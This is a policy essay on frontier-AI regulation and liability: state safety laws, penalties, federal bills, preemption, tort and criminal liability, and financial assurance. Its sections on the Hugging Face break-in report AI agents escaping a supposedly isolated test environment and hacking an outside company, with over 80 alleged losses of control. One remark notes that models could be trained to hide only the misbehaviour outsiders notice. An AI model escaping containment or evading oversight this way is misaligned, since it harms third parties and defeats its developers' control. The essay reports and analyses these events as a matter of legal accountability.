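California's SB 813 might eventually supply better auditors. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for choosing verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Illinois' audit requirement begins that day, so the first audits may have to go ahead without California-approved verifiers. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme voluntary, and the bill's text does not require any developer to hire a verifier.

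SB 813 originally offered developers a much larger reward. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version gave them immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that a designated private body had certified. Under the enacted version, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle the case. The change was sensible because, under the original plan, a mistaken certificate could have left victims with nobody to sue, and verifiers would have competed for customers who badly wanted a certificate.

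Employees may be better placed than auditors to notice a broken promise. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company and send them monthly updates. Illinois's law has nearly the same clause on anonymous reporting, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an improvement on California's rules. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

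### Twelve minutes of revenue

Anthropic reported about $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $84,000 a minute. The table shows how long it would take at that rate to bring in revenue equal to each penalty. The EU penalty is calculated as 3 per cent of the $35 billion reported for twelve months.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York and Illinois, each day without a disclosure statement | $1,000 | Under 1 second |
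| California, each violation; New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 12 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 36 minutes |
| New York before the 2026 amendment, each later violation | $30 million | 6 hours |
| EU, maximum fine | $1.05 billion | 9 days |

New York's legislators cut the penalties in the RAISE Act by nine-tenths. Before the amendment, a first violation could have cost a developer $10 million and each later one $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even those penalties would have been small compared with the cost of delaying a launch. Anthropic's revenue was about $184 million a day in the third quarter. If finishing a promised safety test delayed a release by a day and cost the company 1 per cent of that day's revenue, it would lose $1.8 million, more than California's maximum penalty for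 skipping the test.

A fine in the EU could be larger than the figure in the table. The Commission bases it on turnover in the previous financial year, so a fine in 2027 would depend on turnover for all of 2026. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. The Commission would have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

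The state penalties could also add up. SB 53 caps penalties "per violation" without explaining how to count violations, so a prosecutor might count each misleading statement or missed test separately. It would take more than a thousand violations to match the EU's maximum.

But the state laws can have consequences beyond their small fines. Once a company's framework has legal force, directors who knowingly approve a release that violates it breach their duty of loyalty to the corporation, however small the fine. A lawsuit by an attorney general could also force the company to hand over emails that would interest investors and customers. For a company that cares about its reputation, those consequences are probably worse than a fine equal to 12 minutes of revenue.

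### What Congress has proposed

The most ambitious plan in Congress came from talks between Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the senators' draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Officials would therefore not need a court's approval before blocking a release.

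The senators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January.

In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could therefore cover an unreleased model, which the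 Senate proposal's power over releases might not.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposes an AI Kill Switch Act that would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. An order under the FRONTIER Act would come earlier, but officials would have to act on a prediction that the company could dispute. Under Lieu's bill they would have better evidence, because some of the harm would already have happened. Neither order would help much with a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers.

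Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has published a framework that focuses on reporting. It would cover loss of control over AI agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Unlike the state laws, it does not limit reporting to cases where someone has been injured, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

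Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency could protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research. Some developers say today's models already do this, so the bill's reach would depend largely on how many of the other criteria a model had to meet. Other bills would let victims of AI agents sue or would create new crimes.

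The two leading developers have also asked for federal rules. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Anthropic has proposed legislation with the testing requirements and blocking power Amodei wants.

None of these proposals has become law, and any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January. In November, Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

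### Should federal law replace the states' rules?

The main dispute over any federal bill is preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can bar states from demanding more than federal law does, or it can let them set stricter requirements. Stan reports that the Senate draft would override state AI laws. Trahan's rewrite would override only those weaker than the federal law. If Congress passed a law without audits, the Senate's approach could abolish Illinois' audits before the first one took place, while Trahan's would let them go ahead.

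Developers have a fair case for one national rule. They train a model once and sell it everywhere, so legislators in California or Illinois can set policy for people who never elected them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the three state laws an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers consider them a de facto national standard.

The statutes support Davis Wright Tremaine's view on catastrophic risk. The three states share a definition, a computing threshold, a revenue threshold and a list of ten topics for the framework. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and hires a yearly auditor will meet most of the strictest requirements in all three. "Patchwork" better describes state AI law as a whole, which also covers subjects such as hiring software and chatbots for children.

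The states have also prepared for a federal law. California and New York let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, once state officials have designated it. Illinois lets a developer meet its whole Act this way, but only if the federal standard also requires comparable independent audits. Congress could therefore give developers a single set of rules without overriding the state laws, provided that its rules were strong enough. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agency could release a developer from some of its duties through the contract's terms.

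In December 2025, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force must persuade a judge that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. Free speech may be its most promising argument against disclosure rules. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with the social network X against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. A developer could make the same objection to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that it is asking for facts about a product's safety, as governments do with medicines and cars.

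Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

### What the November elections changed

The elections of 3 November 2026 made that kind of preemption much less likely. According to Lau and colleagues, from January Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote, and Cruz will lose his committee chair.

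Democrats cannot write the law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would have to find four Republicans. To override a presidential veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, or another 31 votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. They could reach those numbers only with a bill that many Republicans liked, such as one that partly preempted state laws. If the parties cannot agree, the state laws stay as they are, which suits supporters of regulation better than it suits developers.

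Democrats can investigate AI companies without the president's consent. Committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony from the companies. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to look at how the companies disclose safety incidents.

The states may act sooner. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Any of those states could copy the Illinois law. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, is moving from California's senate to the US House, where he wants independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them.

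How much voters care about catastrophic risk is harder to judge. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than engineered pathogens.

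### The case against new rules

The Trump administration argues that America is in a race with China, that a tangle of rules would slow American developers, and that government should not regulate harms that have not happened. The argument about China has some force, because a developer that waits for official permission loses time to Chinese rivals. State law does not exempt foreign companies, and New York's Act even covers models that operate only partly in the state. But New York's attorney general would find it very hard to collect a fine from Moonshot AI in Beijing.

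This objection is much stronger against a power to block models than against disclosure. SB 53 lets a developer publish the required information in the safety documents that large companies already issue with each model, so it is hard to see how disclosure could cause America to lose its lead. Waiting for harm to happen is also a poor policy for catastrophes, since the first one could kill thousands of people.

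Giving officials the power to block models carries a different risk, which the administration's own conduct illustrates. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the secretary of commerce, whose department caused Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide in June. An official could use that power to punish a developer that had annoyed the president, or spare one that had pleased him. A right to challenge the order in court would reduce this danger, though a company might lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled.

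### Are the companies writing their own rules?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry getting the government to regulate in the industry's favour. Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing rules that would crush start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

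Amodei is largely right on this point. Start-ups escape most of the duties and all of the large fines, so the state laws give the biggest companies little protection from new competitors. A federal power to block releases could protect established developers more, because they have the staff and money to get through a long approval process.

A better version of the charge is that companies have helped produce laws that require very little of them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both note that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily as "an industry best practice". Legislators then made the practice compulsory but let each company keep writing its own framework. Tougher bills failed or were scaled back after much of the industry strongly opposed them. SB 813 requires the state to include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups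 that will advise it on standards for those companies' auditors.

The companies' supporters can reply that most people who know how to test a frontier model work for a frontier developer, so a legislature that refused their help would write worse rules. The companies also disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI safeguards, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund a rival group that opposes much state regulation. A weak law can also lead to a stronger one, as when Illinois took California's text and added audits within a year.

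These replies justify asking companies for advice, but not letting them decide what counts as passing a test. A government can avoid leaving that decision to companies only if it employs people who can run the tests or judge them. Klobuchar has said that any Senate deal must make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

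## Paying for harm after it happens

Fines under the AI safety statutes go to governments, so anyone harmed by an AI model must sue for damages under tort law, the general rules on compensating people for wrongful harm. Judges developed most of these rules long before AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a developer's duty of care already extends to everyone it foreseeably endangers, whether or not they are customers. A claimant can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, but only after she has been hurt, and she must prove a lot to win.

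### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case she must establish four things:

1. **Duty.** The developer owed her reasonable care.
2. **Breach.** It took less care than a reasonable developer would have.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and was a foreseeable result of it.
4. **Loss.** She suffered a kind of harm for which courts award damages.

Many claims fail because of the kind of loss involved. Courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but are much more reluctant to compensate those who have only lost money. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' own property. By the same reasoning, if an AI-run attack shut down a payments network for a week,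 shops could lose billions of dollars and most of them could have no claim in negligence.

In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that the product was defective, for example because a safer design was feasible or because it lacked a proper warning. In principle she need not prove that the maker was careless, though whether a safer design was reasonable is a similar question. She must also persuade the court that an AI model is a product. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, most courts that had considered the question said software was not a product unless it came inside a physical object. That is changing. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

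Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025. The bill would class AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. Liability would not be strict for every claim. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which argues that the bill would set the American economy back, quotes a clause that makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care".

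Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires the claimant to prove the least. A company that stores explosives in a city must pay for the damage they cause, even if it was careful. Judges decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by considering how serious the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. Training frontier models might qualify because it is rare and possibly very dangerous. But judges seldom add new activities to this category, and they usually stop applying the rule once the dangerous object has been sold.

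### What rivals do counts as evidence

If a developer falls below its industry's safety standards, the claimant has strong evidence of negligence. Meeting those standards helps the developer's defence but does not guarantee success. In 1932, a US court held a tugboat operator liable for not equipping its tugs with working radios, even though this was not standard practice in the industry. Breaking a safety statute can come close to proving negligence if legislators meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

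This gives tort law an advantage over California's SB 53, which holds each company to a framework it wrote itself. In a negligence case, the claimant can compare the developer with its rivals. A company that promised only to "consider" its test results could comply with SB 53 and still lose to a victim who shows that every other large developer would have delayed the release.

The comparison works less well when all the developers skip the same precaution. A jury may then find the whole industry careless, but it will need an expert to explain what the industry should have done, and many of the best-qualified experts work for the defendants.

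### When a user commits the crime

In most misuse cases, someone will have used the model to commit a crime. That person is liable, but may be dead, bankrupt or working for a foreign intelligence service, so the victim will want to sue the developer as well. The developer will argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation.

That defence generally fails if the crime was foreseeable and the developer did too little to prevent it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that developers' own warnings about misuse tend to show it was foreseeable. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk disclosures, which protect it against claims by investors, could therefore help someone injured by its models. The outcome is still uncertain because judges sometimes call harm "unforeseeable" when they simply think it unfair to make the defendant pay. States have disagreed for decades about whether gun makers should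 be liable for shootings, and in 2005 Congress gave the makers broad immunity.

In a lawsuit, British Columbia blames OpenAI for failing to report a ChatGPT user who went on to carry out a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. California's highest court made an exception in 1976, when it held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens somebody must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The province will have to persuade a judge that a company with hundreds of millions of users owes a similar duty.

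### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is a simpler case because no outside criminal was involved. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards removed, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Its agents reached the internet, and about 700 of them took part in a roughly two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later.

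Hugging Face would have a good negligence case. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had described a very similar scenario, in which a computer worm escapes while a company is testing a model's hacking ability and the company may be liable for poor containment. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

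OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". This defence to negligence resembles the tugboat operator's argument that other tugs had no radios either. It would also count against OpenAI if other developers had models that misbehaved in the same way but kept them in better-sealed environments.

It is harder to say what Hugging Face could recover. It presumably had to pay people to investigate, replace stolen credentials and rebuild systems. If a court treated tampering with servers and data as property damage, the company could recover those costs. If not, it would face the same obstacle as the businesses near the gas leak.

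Anti-hacking laws deal with the losses better. California's law lets the owner of a hacked computer recover the cost of checking and repairing it, and the federal law allows a claim for losses of at least $5,000. But both apply only to people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI can say it didn't know about the break-in. A California law in force since January 2026 stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", but that doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew.

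| Theory | Main thing Hugging Face would have to prove | Prospects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Careless containment, and a loss that courts compensate | Good on fault, less certain on losses |
| Product liability | A defect in a product that OpenAI had put on the market | Poor, since OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | A grave risk that reasonable care could not remove | Uncertain |
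| Anti-hacking laws | Knowing or intentional access | Doubtful, unless managers knew the agents had escaped |

It is uncertain whether courts would apply strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. Running hacking agents with their safeguards off is a lot like storing explosives, and OpenAI had not handed the agents to anyone else. But California blames a flawed testing environment and poor oversight, and evidence of such carelessness weakens the case for strict liability. Judges have less need of it if better containment would have prevented the attack. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a chemical spill from a railway car because ordinary care could have prevented the leak.

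### Who has sued

Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action over the hack, and Nvidia then agreed to buy it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, so a company in Hugging Face's position has business reasons to forgive a break-in, whoever was at fault.

Others have sued instead, but not for Hugging Face's losses. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued in San Francisco on 29 September. It seeks an order forbidding OpenAI to access other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through agents, but no damages. Since LASST wasn't hacked, it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and has to show an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports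 that the group cites dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had diverted staff time to counter the insurer's policy. OpenAI calls the LASST suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November under the same law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. He says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

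If a judge counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company valued at $1.25 trillion. Penalties on the misleading-statements claim could be much larger, because California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh.

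Bonta's suit is probably not mainly about money. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that a judge could order better monitoring of the agents and that the exchange of evidence might produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could leave that account incomplete.

In a broader case, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, before the break-in, over ChatGPT's alleged dangers. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the state's claims. In late September, Florida asked for a temporary order against developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. A judge may therefore rule on whether these legal theories can apply to an AI developer before anyone seeks damages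 for the break-in.

### Charging small accidents for big risks

Even if Hugging Face had sued and won, OpenAI would have paid only for the break-in, not for the risk that agents that escape their developer's control might one day do something far worse. After a catastrophe, there might be no solvent company left to sue, or no working court to hear the case.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He would have courts add the expected cost of the uncompensable catastrophe to the damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Let *L* be the catastrophe's expected loss, *q* the probability of a revealing accident, and *D* the extra damages. The developer should expect to pay as much as the risk it creates:

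*q* × *D* = *L*, so *D* = *L* / *q*

Take a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and a 1 per cent chance of a revealing accident:

- *L* = $10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion
- *D* = $1 billion ÷ 0.01 = $100 billion

A trillion-dollar developer could survive a $100 billion bill and would work hard to avoid one. If warning accidents were ten times rarer, the bill would be $1 trillion and the company would be judgment-proof again. The proposal therefore works only if warning accidents are reasonably common.

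It also needs a sensible definition of an accident. If a developer expected 80 losses of control a year and *L* was still $1 billion for the year, it should pay only $12.5 million extra for each. Charging $100 billion for each would come to an absurd $8 trillion.

The extra money would be a form of punitive damages, which are meant to deter and punish rather than compensate. California allows these only when there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a corporation pays only if someone senior was involved. Weil would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, since a well-meaning company can also impose enormous risks.

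The US Constitution is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. If the clean-up at Hugging Face cost $20 million, a punitive award of nine times that would be $180 million, less than a five-hundredth of what the formula requires in the example. At that ratio, the accident would have to do about $11 billion in damage to support the full charge.

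Weil's supporters can point to *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award, 526 times the actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, a group that would include nearly everyone an AI catastrophe might kill. A legislature would do better to create a separate charge payable to the state. Judges would then ask whether the charge was grossly disproportionate under the ban on excessive fines, which is an easier test to pass.

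Someone then has to estimate *L*. The claimant's expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and the developer's expert might put it at 1 in 100,000. The extra damages would be $1 trillion on the first estimate and $10 billion on the second, and a jury has no good way to choose between them. Jurors who have just heard about a frightening accident will also tend to overestimate how likely it was, which makes *q* too high and the damages too low.

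An accurate estimate of *L* isn't strictly necessary, because existing law in effect sets it at zero and even a cautious guess would be an improvement. But a company facing a $100 billion charge would have a strong incentive to hide the accident or pay the victim to keep quiet. The scheme also assumes that preventing the small accident makes the catastrophe less likely. If a developer trained its models to avoid only the kinds of misbehavior that outsiders notice, it would escape the charge without reducing the danger.

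### Strict liability or a shield

Legislators have proposals for making developers liable more often, and at least one for making them liable less often.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for the states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges would no longer have to decide whether they are. Victims of a catastrophe could sue without proving fault or a defect. They could recover full damages from any one of the developers that contributed to the model, and that developer would then have to pursue the others for their share.

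Businesses and ordinary users would not be liable under the Act, though other laws would still apply to them. The bill would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability to its customers. Dickinson Wright reports one example, a large provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

The bill is unusually generous to people outside the United States. It would apply if the model was available in the enacting state, so a family in Nairobi could in principle sue in an American court. But the bill does not require insurance, so it would not improve the family's chances of collecting from a bankrupt developer. It also does not specify what happens when a criminal uses a closed model, so a court would still have to decide whether the model "caused" the harm.

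Illinois considered the opposite approach in SB 3444, which OpenAI backed. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Legislators instead passed SB 315, the audit law.

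| | Future of Life Institute's bill | Illinois SB 3444 | AI Agent Accountability Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is liable | Frontier developers | Frontier developers outside the shield | Developers and operators of AI agents |
| Fault needed | None | Intent or recklessness, if the developer published its reports | Developers: no reasonable safeguards, despite reason to know the agent could hack. Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage |
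| Harm covered | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Damage or loss from hacking |
| Criminal penalties | No | No | Yes |

If a developer was careless but not reckless and its model killed 99 people, neither state bill would apply, and the families would have to prove negligence. If the model killed 100, the institute's bill would no longer require the families to prove anything about the developer's conduct, while SB 3444 could bar all their claims.

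There are reasonable arguments for limiting AI developers' liability. A careful company should perhaps not go bankrupt because a stranger misused its product, and unlimited liability may keep useful models off the market. But SB 3444 would have protected careless companies too, if they published reports whose contents they largely controlled. It would also have applied to a $2 billion disaster that a trillion-dollar developer could easily pay for. Limiting liability makes more sense when the damages would come close to bankrupting the company.

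The third proposal in the table came out of a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 about attacks by "rogue" AI agents. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. The day after the hearing, Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, and Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would extend the federal anti-hacking law to agents and let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop violations.

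Unlike the institute's bill, this one would cover something as small as the Hugging Face break-in. It would also avoid the problem of intent, because OpenAI obviously knew that agents it was testing for hacking ability might be able to hack. The main question in the case would be whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that hackers should answer for their own hacks, and compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison works for a human hacker using an AI tool, but not for the Hugging Face case, in which an AI left its developer's systems and carried out the hack on its own.

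The bill's prospects were poor. Many Republicans at the hearing worried more about losing ground to China. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. A House Democrat circulated a separate draft on 7 October that would make it easier for victims to sue developers.

### Europe keeps one directive and drops another

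The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers AI systems sold in the EU from 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the judge can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the maker owes the claimant.

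These rules would help a European injured by a defective model but not Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim and the directive does not cover property used solely for business. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market, so it would not be liable for an experimental model that escaped from a laboratory.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of that gap by helping claimants, including companies, prove fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a developer's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses must therefore rely on the differing fault rules of the EU's 27 member states.

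### Should anyone go to prison?

American prosecutors can already charge a company with crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, but they must show that an employee committed a crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the September hearing that existing law is a poor fit when no human intended the hacking, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The Hawley-Murphy bill would fix that for future cases, but prosecutors could not use it to charge anyone over the July break-in because the Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

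The best argument for criminal liability is that the threat of prison can deter executives even when their company could never pay for the harm, as with a $5 trillion disaster. Executives also can't pass a prison sentence on to an insurer or the stockholders. Murphy wants company heads to "develop responsibly or face prison time". Prosecutors also don't need the victim to sue, which matters when the victim does business with the culprit.

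Experience with other industries is less encouraging. After the Massey Energy mine explosion, the company's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, went to prison for a year for conspiring to break mine-safety rules, but a jury acquitted him of the more serious charges. The California utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started. Its criminal fine was about $3.5 million and nobody went to prison, while its civil settlement with wildfire victims was worth $13.5 billion.

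The Senate bill would also criminalize something close to ordinary carelessness. A developer would be guilty if it lacked "reasonable" safeguards, and nobody has established what those are. Senators negotiating a separate duty of care had the same difficulty, and Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable under their draft (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Prosecutors would have wide discretion over whom to charge, and the president they serve under has already quarrelled with a leading developer.

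Fear of prosecution could also make companies less honest about accidents. Bot Mutiny notes that LASST built much of its complaint from OpenAI's own technical report and METR's independent review of the break-in. If engineers could go to prison because of such documents, their lawyers would tell them not to put anything in writing.

That objection applies much less to punishing people who hide an accident, lie to investigators or knowingly let a dangerous test continue. Prosecutors can prove these acts without settling what a reasonable safeguard is, and an engineer who reports a problem promptly has little to fear from such penalties.

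## Money set aside before harm happens

A victim who wins in court still has to collect the money. PG&E, the California utility, went bankrupt in January 2019 facing about $30 billion in wildfire claims. Half of its settlement with the victims came in its own shares, so the value of their compensation depended on the company's share price. By 2024 the settlement trust had paid them about 70 per cent of the value it had put on their claims.

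Financial assurance requires a company to arrange money to cover harm before any harm occurs. Without it, victims of an AI developer might recover less than PG&E's victims did, because PG&E had power lines and customers who could not easily leave, while little of an AI developer's value would survive a catastrophe. Financial assurance can also prevent harm if whoever provides the money checks how the company behaves, but some schemes pay victims reliably without improving safety.

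### Who puts up the money

| Form | Who pays the victims | Does a careless company pay more beforehand? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, up to the policy's limit | Yes, if the insurer can judge the risk | Car insurance |
| Bond | A bank or bonding company, which then reclaims the money from the company | Yes, if the issuer can judge the risk | Restoring land after mining |
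| Capital reserve | The company, from money it must keep | Only if a regulator sets the reserve by risk | Banks |
| Industry pool | Other companies in the industry | Depends on the pool's rules | Nuclear power |
| Levy | A public fund | Usually not | Oil spills |
| State guarantee above a cap | Taxpayers | Only if the government charges for the guarantee | Terrorism insurance |

A bond protects the public only if its backer can pay, and a trillion-dollar AI developer would probably ask to back its own. American coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring land they have mined, but some states let large ones "self-bond", which means promising to pay out of their own assets. Alpha, Arch and Peabody went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with roughly $2 billion of these promises outstanding, and regulators had to bargain with them over the clean-up.

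A capital reserve helps victims if other creditors cannot reach it first. Its effect on safety is more doubtful. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk probably would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for a major accident.

Levies do the least to make companies careful. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Evidence from petrol stations suggests that pricing by risk reduces harm. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, estimates that Michigan cut leaks from underground fuel tanks by more than 20 per cent when it stopped paying for them out of a state fund and left owners to buy private insurance.

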